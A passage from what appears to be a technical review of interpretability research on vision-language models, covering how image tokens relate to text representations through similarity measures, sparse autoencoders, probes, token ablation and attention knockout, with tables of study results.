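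Shukor and Cord froze language models and trained only connectors for images, video and audio. Image and text tokens stayed in separate cones even though they passed through the same layers. The similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Vicuna-7B, a text-only language model, and 0.15 in a LLaVA variant. But similarity rose with depth and as the connector trained, although no training objective rewarded it directly. Shukor and Cord call this implicit multimodal alignment. Similarity was much higher, at 0.45 and 0.58, for the outputs that attention and feed-forward networks compute inside a layer, before the model adds them to the running vector. This would fit the first arrangement in the example, where the model applies similar processing to vectors that keep a large offset.

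They also found that largely the same weights process images, audio and text. For each dataset they kept the weights with the highest importance scores, and the sets for different modalities shared about two thirds of their combined members. Much of this overlap is expected, because two random selections of 70% of the weights would share 54% by the same measure. The importance score also depends partly on a weight's size, which is the same for every input.

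Rising similarity may not reflect content at all. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the connector's output with random noise of the same length in 13 VLMs. Accuracy fell by 38–50 percentage points, but four standard similarity measures couldn't reliably tell the noise from real images. In deep layers, the closest pair of directions in the two groups had a cosine near 1 with either input. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the feed-forward networks, whose output matrices favour a few directions. If such a matrix pulls image tokens to within an angle $\theta_X$ of a common direction and text tokens to within $\theta_Y$, the similarity of the closest directions is at least

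$$\cos(\theta_X + \theta_Y)$$

This bound does not depend on whether the image and text are related. However, the similarity of the second-closest pair of directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped sharply for noise but stayed high for real images. Raw similarity curves, including those of Shukor and Cord, are therefore weak evidence of a shared format unless the researchers also test noise or mismatched image-text pairs.

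The gap also persists in newer models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, compared image and text key vectors, which help determine how much attention each token gets. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, image and text keys in the first layer of three VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, differed by 0.57–0.95, compared with at most 0.09 between two samples of the same modality. They argue that this difference makes models neglect images in favour of text. Even if they are right, we learn little about format from it. If every image key contains the same offset $\delta$, a query $q$ adds the same amount, $q \cdot \delta$, to each image token's score. Ignoring position encoding, this changes the total attention to the image but not which patch gets the most.

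### Breaking image tokens into features learned from text

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a model's vectors from a few active features. It maps a vector $h$ to a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Training keeps $\hat h$ close to $h$ while penalising active features, so that each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as "red". Researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it most.

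In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders trained on text to test image tokens. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear connector. Because the language model never changed, its existing autoencoders still described the features it uses for text. The resulting vision-language model was usable but weak. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.0%.

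The first measure was the reconstruction error at each layer, averaged over the $N$ image tokens $v_i^\ell$. The second was the share of the autoencoder's $d$ features that were active:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert v_i^\ell - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v_i^\ell) \big\rVert^2, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z_i^\ell \big\rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. If image tokens consist of language features, both values should be about as low as they are for text. For the third measure, the researchers discarded features that are active very often, took the three strongest remaining features in each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels matched something in the image. As a baseline, they ran the same language model on text that stated the relevant information.

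All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with language features in earlier layers and fully mapped onto them by around that layer. The third measure is the best evidence that the later match reflects the content of the image, because noise would be unlikely to activate features that match the picture. The first two are more ambiguous, since feed-forward networks could also make any input easier to reconstruct by pushing it towards common directions.

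The early mismatch is harder to interpret because all three measures are sensitive to a vector's length. Doubling an image token's length roughly quadruples its squared error and pushes more features past the threshold. The longest tokens also dominate the choice of the three strongest features. Shukor and Cord, and later Krojer and colleagues, found that image tokens are often much longer than text tokens in frozen language models. If that was true here, the early layers may have looked less text-like than they were. Rescaling the image tokens to the length of text tokens before applying the autoencoder would show how much length affects the results.

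Training an autoencoder on both modalities doesn't remove the difficulty. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this with activations from five layers of a VLM, so that the autoencoder can also learn features that text alone would not reveal. But *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard autoencoders trained on image and text vectors from CLIP-type models learn features that mostly respond to only one modality, even where the meanings correspond. In the example above, an autoencoder could similarly use one fewer active feature by merging "picture" and "red". Finding few shared features is therefore weaker evidence of separate representations than finding many is of shared ones. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) did find shared features in LLaVA-1.5. For most classes it examined, the most active 1% of features for an image overlapped with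 those for text of the same class, though it describes this result as preliminary.

### The semantic hub and steering with words

Wu and colleagues propose a more general "semantic hub" hypothesis, in which a model's early layers map every kind of input into a common space, its middle layers compute in that space, and its last layers turn the result into output. They took the term from neuroscience, where it means a brain region that integrates information from separate areas for sight, hearing and other senses.

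For images, they took 1,000 captioned photographs and, in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, subtracted the average similarity of mismatched image-caption pairs from that of matched pairs. Matched pairs were more similar in both models. A common direction imposed by the weights raises both averages, so the subtraction largely cancels it out. Wang and colleagues' objection therefore applies less to this result than to a raw similarity curve.

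Even so, similarity can't show that later layers use the shared part. The colour replacements in Chameleon, described earlier, suggest that they do. The inserted vector was the output-matrix vector for the new colour's name minus the one for the old colour's name. A model that had only become more likely to output the new colour might have named it for both halves of the picture, so Wu and colleagues required the model to still name the other half's colour correctly.

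However, Chameleon may have copied the inserted word into its answer, as it could from a written prompt. Ruling this out requires a question whose answer must be inferred from the colour. Wu and colleagues tried questions about spatial relations and about which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer these even without the intervention. A similar test did work on SALMONN, an audio-language model. When they added the difference between two animals' names to the tokens of an animal's call, SALMONN's answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted accordingly. Copying can't explain this effect, because the inserted word was not the answer.

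Chameleon's image tokens were also much less word-like than the steering result suggests. Using the logit lens, Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA's image patches matched the names of the objects they showed far better than they matched random names. Chameleon's patches matched the correct names better in only one middle layer, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

Newer steering experiments show that text-derived vectors can have a strong causal effect on image processing despite low similarity to image-derived ones. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derived emotion vectors from text and added them to the image tokens of photographed faces in Qwen3-VL. These vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with the image-derived vectors, but they raised the log-probability of the matching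 emotion by 6.07 on one dataset and 4.77 on another, nearly as much as the image-derived vectors did. Using text-derived vectors in place of image-derived ones also worked in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. One explanation is that the model identifies emotion using the small component the vectors share, while the rest reflects incidental properties of faces or sentences. The text vectors might also directly promote the emotion's name, and measuring that name's probability can't rule this out.

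*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) extends the test to models that generate images as well as text. A vector built only from one modality could steer the other without adaptation, but it had to be applied more strongly, as we would expect if only part of it carried over. This puts these models somewhere between the two arrangements in the example.

### Why some studies find the match early and others late

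Krojer and colleagues found readable text matches for image tokens from the input onward, in frozen language models much like the one Venhoff and colleagues used. The two studies differ most obviously in their reference vectors. Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens at each layer only with language features from that same layer. With LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues could match them with text from any of eight layers, and they found that image tokens in early layers were closest to text from the middle layers. An autoencoder for layer 1 can't represent an image token well if the token's closest text matches are in layer 8 or 16.

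Image tokens change slowly in frozen models, as Shukor and Cord also observed, which supports this explanation. If they also change slowly in Gemma, the references may have moved towards the image tokens more than the image tokens moved towards the references. But this can't fully explain the result, because even a token with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its original vector has 36% of its squared length in new directions, which is enough for the layers to add text features.

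Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found that text and image representations match early, without using references from other layers. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its tokens at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the adjustment, what the image showed. For images made at layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons when given the category as a hint. The result for seasons is less impressive because guessing among four would give 25%. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Still, some animal images showed features such as stripes or a trunk, which would be unlikely if the directions for animals in text and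 images were unrelated.

Wybitul and colleagues removed the offset by subtracting the average vector of 100 words from the text vector and the average vector of a plain grey image from the image tokens. In the worked example, a similar subtraction raises the similarity of a picture and its description from −0.64 to 1. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the offset from text features, along with the rest of its input. LatentLens doesn't subtract the offset either, but it only ranks text vectors against each other, and an offset lowers all their scores by a similar amount, so in the example the nearest description to the red square is still "red square".

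| Study | Text references | Effect of a constant offset | Where the match appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Features of the same layer | Can make image tokens look unlike text | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context from eight layers | Mostly cancels when ranking words | At the input, with text from later layers |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Words at the same layer | Largely removed | Layer 1 of 34 |

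Much of the conflict therefore probably comes from how the studies choose and treat their references, including which layer they take them from and how they handle offset and length. The studies also use different standards. A lens can succeed if just one direction in the image token matches a word, whereas reconstruction error is low only if most of the vector consists of language features. So the same token might contain a usable direction for "square" at the input and become mostly text-like only by layer 18.

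The offset may also affect the Mid-Layer Leap. It cancels when LatentLens ranks words within one layer, but text vectors from different layers have different common components, and one layer's might lie closer to the image tokens. That would fit the Qwen2-7B and SigLIP combination, where image tokens from every layer matched text from layer 16. The common component would then determine which layer an image token matches, and the token's content would determine which word. Centring the text vectors separately for each layer would test this.

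Another difference is that Gemma 3's language model was trained on images as well as text, so its early layers may have adapted to visual input in a way that Gemma 2's could not. Wybitul and colleagues also saw recognition collapse in the middle layers, where a semantic hub should make it easiest. They caution that an image may fail simply because the optimisation failed, so their results set only a lower limit on alignment. This caveat doesn't apply to the successes in early layers, which are hard to reconcile with the view that image and text representations have nothing in common until late in the network.

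## What trained probes recover that the model does not use

Image tokens can contain visual detail that resembles no text, which lenses and similarity scores would miss. A probe can find such detail. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal vectors, while the model itself stays fixed. To test whether image tokens carry the colour of the square in the running example, they would collect tokens $h$ from many pictures, label each one as red or not red, and fit the weights $w$ and $b$ in

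$$P(\text{red} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They would then measure the probe's accuracy on new pictures.

High probe accuracy means little without controls, because a powerful enough classifier could recover an object's colour from the raw pixels too. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare the result with the same probe on an earlier stage of processing or on an untrained network. They also check for shortcuts. If most squares in the training pictures are red, a probe could detect the shape and guess the colour. Testing it on blue squares would reveal this.

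Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a token is $h = (s, c)$, where $s$ encodes shape and $c$ encodes colour, and later layers use only $s$. A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ recovers the colour perfectly, but changing $c$ does not change the model's answer.

### Vision encoders that outperform the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared what vision encoders make available with what complete VLMs answer. The study used four encoders, each joined by a trained connector to the same frozen language model, Vicuna v1.5. Each encoder had the same weights inside the VLM as on its own, so any loss must arise after the encoder.

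Three of the six tasks use a marked point in one picture and four candidate points in another. The correct candidate is the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), the same point of a scene under new lighting or from a new viewpoint (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The other three tasks are to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two pictures matches the art style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object.

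Most of the readouts needed no training. For the point-matching tasks, the researchers chose the candidate whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's vector. Only the depth task required a trained network on top of the encoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the four encoders.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, read directly | VLM with DINOv2 | Same VLM, blank image | CLIP, read directly | VLM with CLIP |
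|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Different object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The VLMs did little better with the picture than with a blank image, except on depth and art style. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five tasks when read directly, but the VLM built on it was never the best. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had tuned the encoders for those models, showed a similar gap between reading the encoder directly and using the full VLM.

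To find where the loss occurs, Fu and colleagues traced four tasks through the layers. The direct readouts worked about as well on image tokens in the connector and the language model as on the encoder's output. The main exceptions were sharp drops in the last layer for DINOv2 on object affordance and art style. Poor prompting didn't explain the gap, since adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt, trained on 1,000 examples of the task, brought only small gains. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector on most tasks, and weakened the model's preference for particular answer letters. Fu and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the language model's ability to use visual information.

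The direct readout has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tell it where the marked points are, while the VLM has to find them. Before fine-tuning, no attention layer or head consistently highlighted the points, and fine-tuning the language model improved this. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the VLM failing to find the points, and it might compare them well enough if it found them.

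Language models also use visual features well in other settings. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) blocked parts of self-attention in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. It found that CLIP's features give the language model semantic information it can read immediately, and that the language model largely compensates when features carry less context. The bottleneck Fu and colleagues describe may therefore be specific to tasks such as matching points, which captions and ordinary questions rarely require.

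### What the stored keys and values contain

Other tokens never receive an image token's full vector $h$. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value from it:

$$k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h$$

In attention, other tokens receive only a patch's value vector, which $W_V$ computes from the patch's hidden state $h$. If $W_V$ removes a property, the question tokens cannot get it from that patch in that layer, even if a probe can read it accurately from $h$. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the value vectors directly in three VLMs.

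They used four segmentation tasks, which involve identifying an object's patches from the values, and two correspondence tasks, which involve matching points between pictures or following an object through a video. Only one task used a trained classifier, which was trained on five labelled examples. For two others, they ran a class name or a description through the language model and selected the patches whose values had the largest dot product with the resulting text vector.

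In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the best values outperformed the connector's output on all six tasks. Accuracy on semantic correspondence rose from 36.9% to 46.1%, and in the task of finding a described object, overlap with the correct region rose from 59.6% to 64.8%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from 112 sets of values (four in each of 28 layers). The SigLIP encoder, before its training as part of the VLM, still did better on three of the segmentation tasks. On average, segmentation improved up to about the middle of the network and then fell steeply. Correspondence peaked earlier, around layer 10. The two tasks that compare values with text vectors improved until layers 17 or 18, which suggests that image and text values grow more alike well into the network.

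Text placed before the image can change these values because the causal mask lets image tokens attend to it. Liu and colleagues added a caption, the object's name, or a description of the scene.

| Text before the image | Described object | Semantic correspondence | Street scenes by day | Highway scenes by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
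| Random | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong name or scene | not tested | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Random and wrong text lowered the scores, so the gains depend on the text's content. But the gains were small except for night scenes, and these improvements in what the values contain may not carry over to answers. In Abhinandan and colleagues' experiment, putting the question first also changed the image tokens, but accuracy fell.

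Liu and colleagues also compared the values with the model's answers on the same questions. On art style, the values gave the correct answer and the model a wrong one in 33.3% of all cases, or 72% of the model's errors. The task has only two options, so random guessing would be correct on half of the model's errors. On a visual similarity task, also with two options, the values gave the correct answer in 89% of the model's errors. On semantic correspondence, where the readout had no list of options to choose from, the figure was only 12%.

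Some image information even seems to reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues found sets of image keys that barely changed from one picture to another. Blocking text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking similar keys in the early layers lowered the score to 65.1, so keys that hardly depend on the picture can still contribute to accuracy.

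### How many errors come from unused information

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) divide a VLM's errors into those where the model never represented the visual information it needed and those where it did but still answered wrongly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

Their probe starts from the logit lens. For each image token $i$ on the object and each layer $\ell$, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. With "red" as the correct answer and $C$ as the set of other colour words, the score is

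$$s_\ell(i) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{u \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(i, u) > \mathrm{rank}_\ell(i, \text{red})\big]$$

The researchers combined the scores of all tokens on the object into one number per layer and trained a logistic regression on these numbers to tell the object's true attributes from false ones. A second probe tested for the object itself, and the researchers counted the information as present only if both probes gave a positive result. On new images, the best combination ranked a true case above a false one 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. The attribute probe also worked for colours, materials and shapes left out of its training, so it had not just memorised particular words.

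The probes found the necessary information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probes, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the information present, and $m$ the share in which the probes find nothing. Then

$$m = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{present})\,\mu + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})\,(1-\mu) \;\ge\; P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})\,(1-\mu)$$

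Nobody can observe $P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})$, because nobody knows in which errors the information is really absent. The researchers therefore added noise to the object in the picture and measured the share $m_-$ of the original errors in which the probes now found nothing. They assume that the probes miss at least this often when the information is truly absent, which gives

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

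The resulting lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. A similar argument gives an upper bound, using pictures with blurred surroundings to emphasise the object, but the blurring had little effect, so the upper bound is less informative.

The lower bounds depend heavily on the assumption. The published figures imply that $m_-$ was about 69% for LLaVA and 77% for Qwen. If the probes missed only half of the cases in which the information is absent, perhaps because they pick up cues that merely correlate with the right answer, the bounds would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors come from unused information is therefore fairly robust for LLaVA and less so for Qwen. This conclusion covers only simple attributes, and "unused" includes cases where the model failed to find the object, since the probes are given its location from the dataset.

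An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues offers some support. Increasing the attention of all text tokens to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found the information and 12% of the others. Larger or clearer objects might be easier to probe, and errors about them easier to correct, which could explain part of the difference. Misdirected attention is unlikely to be the whole problem, because *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that deeper layers often attend to the relevant region even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that region still improved accuracy in several families of VLMs.

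### A test of whether the signal matters

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that models often represent the right answer when they give a wrong one, but argues that this signal has no effect on the output. Zhang applied the logit lens at the final token in three VLMs. In 68–91% of the models' errors on POPE, the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. Replacing the vectors in those layers with vectors from other examples almost never corrected the answer. The exception was one attention head in InternVL3-8B, where replacement corrected 26% of errors.

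Both halves of the argument are doubtful. Middle layers favoured "yes" in 95–100% of the errors where the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". A constant lean towards "yes", regardless of the picture, would produce the same pattern. Zhang also tried to correct the errors with replacement vectors from examples where the model's wrong answer would have been right. For example, when the model wrongly said "no", he inserted vectors from a run that had correctly answered "no". The answer should stay "no" whether or not those layers matter, so the null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the signal.

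### Detail that the model may be unable to read

In these findings, the image tokens keep detail that no answer reflects, which is evidence that a VLM does not reduce an image to words on entry. In the low-level matching task, for example, a caption might describe all four candidate points as "wall" and so fail to distinguish them. However, some of the task's image pairs may differ only in lighting, in which case the right point would be at the same place in both images and position alone could identify it. The results with the squiggles that Shahgir and colleagues used are harder to explain without retained visual detail. They attribute the failure to use such detail to the lack of a name for it.

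Information the model does not use can also be in a text-like format. Veikherman and colleagues' probe uses the model's own output vocabulary, so the colours and materials it finds can be read as words, at least in the sense that "red" ranks above "blue", though both may rank far below thousands of unrelated words.

However, a probe may extract information that the language model has no means of reading. A researcher can easily compute the cosine similarity between patches of two pictures, but a language model can compare them only if its attention weights happen to do so. Testing the attention values narrows this gap without closing it, because attention averages values rather than comparing them. The results of Fu and colleagues fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning the language model helped, while learned prompts, which leave its weights unchanged, barely did. Fine-tuning may have created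 the ability to read these features, in which case the original model did not overlook anything it could have used. The features would then rule out a complete reduction to words, but they would not be evidence for a modality-specific format, which requires that the model can use the information.

The reply is less convincing for colours and materials. Among errors where the probes had found the information, increasing attention to the object corrected a quarter without changing any weights. The model could therefore probably already read the information in at least some of the corrected cases. For the other three quarters, it is unclear whether the model cannot read the information or whether something else outweighs it.

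## Deleting image tokens and blocking attention

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a model needs some information, researchers can remove it and check whether the model's answers get worse. Token ablation deletes or overwrites image tokens, while attention knockout keeps the tokens but stops one group of tokens from attending to another. Neither method directly shows what format the information had.

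A common form of ablation replaces the chosen tokens with an average:

$$h_i \leftarrow \bar h \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

Here $h_i$ is the image token for patch $i$ at the language model's input, $S$ is the set of tokens to overwrite, and $\bar h$ is the mean image token over many unrelated pictures. The replacement is the mean rather than zero because image tokens usually have large norms, so a zero vector would be unlike anything the language model normally receives. In the running example, a researcher could overwrite the tokens for the square's patches and check whether the model still answers "a square".

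Attention knockout adds a second mask, $M^{\text{ko}}$, to the causal mask before the softmax. In the notation of *What's in the Image?*, with $P_{\text{src}}$ the positions to hide and $P_{\text{tgt}}$ the positions that may no longer read them, it is

$$M^{\text{ko}}_{pq} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } q \in P_{\text{src}} \text{ and } p \in P_{\text{tgt}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

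Researchers can stop the final token from attending to the image tokens, which blocks the direct pathway, or stop the query tokens from attending to them, which blocks the text-mediated pathway. They can do either in all layers or only in some.

Knockout also increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens. Weights sum to 1, so if the hidden tokens had a combined weight of $\beta$, every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 2.5 when $\beta = 0.6$. This increase can lower accuracy even if the hidden tokens contained nothing the model needed.

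### Where an object's information sits

The vision encoder's self-attention could spread information about an object across the whole image. Some earlier work suggested that a few image tokens with unusually large norms, called register tokens, collect information about the whole image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) tested these possibilities by ablating tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It used simple photographs that contained a single small object of a given kind, and kept only those where the model named the object in the original but not when noise covered it. This excluded objects that the model guesses from their surroundings.

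The researchers asked the model to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of initially correct identifications that became wrong.

| Tokens overwritten | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
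| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The gradient scores estimate how strongly each token pushes the model towards answering that the object is present, so tokens chosen by these scores are a demanding comparison. Overwriting the object's tokens and their neighbours still did more damage than overwriting those tokens, and far more than overwriting 250 random ones. The information therefore stays close to the object's place in the picture, though it spills over into adjacent tokens. The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 pictures, although the full dataset has 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern on what seems to be a larger sample. Random tokens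 are scattered, whereas the object and its neighbours form a solid block, so a useful missing control would be to overwrite a block of the same size elsewhere in the picture. This would show how much of the damage comes from overwriting any solid block.

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that image tokens increasingly decode to words for the objects they show in later layers. In 170 photographs with larger objects, the object's class name was the top word for 23.7% of the object's tokens at each picture's best layer, on average layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was only 6.5%, again in a late layer. Counting only exact class names understates how much is readable, since some tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam", probably for "diamond", while choosing the best layer for each picture overstates it. The increase across layers may also partly result from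 the method, because the logit lens misses matches in early layers that LatentLens later found.

Ablation can check such lens readings. In a picture of apples, the lens returned numbers at background tokens, suggesting that those tokens held a count. Overwriting the tokens didn't change the description, and the lens still returned the numbers. Apparently, the language model had produced the numbers itself and didn't need them at those positions to describe the picture.

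### Conflicting results from 2024

The ablations show which image tokens matter, but not which other tokens take information from them. To test this on their open questions, Neo and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the object's tokens and those next to them. Doing this in layers 15–24 reduced relative performance to 0.82, where 1 means no effect and 0 means every answer is wrong. Doing it in all layers reduced it to 0.67. They concluded that the final token extracts information about the object directly, in the middle to late layers. They also tested a proposal that the model first gathers visual information in the last row of image tokens. Blocking that row's attention to the rest of the image had no effect.

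But performance remained at two thirds of its normal level when the final token could not attend to the object in any layer. The experiment never blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, so it could not measure how much information reached the final token through them.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested both routes in four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, kept those the models answered correctly, and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, from $p_1$ before the knockout to $p_2$ after it:

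$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

Each attention knockout covered nine layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question tokens' attention to the image in roughly the first five layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average. A second drop, of about 21% for four of the six question types, appeared around layer 10. Blocking the final token's attention to the question in the middle layers also lowered the probability, by up to about 30% for one type. Blocking the final token's attention to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight one on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?". Visual information therefore seemed to reach the final token through the question tokens on all six types.

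Zhang and colleagues then separated the image tokens on objects mentioned in the question from the rest. The object tokens caused most of the second drop, and the other tokens caused most of the first. They describe this as two stages, in which the question tokens first receive information from the whole picture and then from the relevant objects.

*What's in the Image?* found that the model uses both routes. InternVL2-76B described 80 photographs, and a language model compared the objects in each description with those in the description generated without any intervention, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented objects. Because the judge was inconsistent, even nearly unaffected descriptions scored only about 0.8. When the generated words could not attend to the image tokens, the score was 0.4. The model still named the main objects and some of their spatial relations,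 so the tokens of "describe the image" must have held this information. It left out smaller objects, such as a bagel or a smartphone. When the model had named these missing objects in its original descriptions, its attention in layers 30–40 of 80 peaked on or right beside the correct object in 73% of cases, compared with 10% in the first ten layers.

A further test shows what kind of information the query tokens hold. After requesting a description, the researchers discarded the image tokens, kept only the query tokens, and asked new yes/no questions. Average accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% with the whole image and 50% for guessing. The model correctly answered 73.5% of questions about scene type but only 46.7% of those about colour or number. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81%. For the picture of the square and the circle, the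 query tokens of a general request might therefore convey that there are two shapes but not their colours.

When the query tokens could not attend to the image, the F1 score fell to 0. The model replied that it had no access to visual content, or repeated "I'm sorry", even though its generated words could still attend to the image. The query tokens may have lacked any sign that a picture was present, and this could trigger a refusal regardless of what later tokens could access. The drop therefore may not show that the text-mediated pathway is indispensable.

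These early findings conflict. On LLaVA models, one study suggests that the final token gets information about objects directly from the image, and another that it gets hardly any information directly from the image. Differences in the questions may explain much of this conflict. In three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used, the question already contains the answer, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". The model could mark the correct option at that option's token, and the final token could copy it from there. An open question like "What is on the bed?" contains no such token, and the one type for which Zhang and colleagues saw some direct transfer from the image was also open. In the activation swaps by Salazar and colleagues, the tokens that determined the answer changed with the task, which supports this explanation.

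### A single token after the image

All the models in these experiments join a separately trained encoder to a language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from scratch to generate both images and text. Chameleon and Emu3 represent an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and their encoder captures local appearance more than meaning.

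When the researchers clustered these two models' vectors at each layer, every cluster contained only image vectors or only text vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision, the two mixed within clusters in the late layers, and a score that equals 1 when no cluster is mixed fell to about 0.6. Separate clusters, like the modality gap in CLIP, could come from a constant offset between image and text vectors, so they do not rule out a shared semantic format.

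The researchers then asked how information crosses from one group to the other. An end-of-image token marks where the image stops and the text begins. In Chameleon and Emu3, text tokens attended to it heavily, and its vectors were similar for pictures of the same kind of animal. Attention alone would have been misleading, because in the middle and late layers of Chameleon-7B, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image, but its vector contained almost no information about the animal.

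Serra and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

| Model | Hidden from the text | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Captions (Flickr30k) | Naming animals (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
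| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

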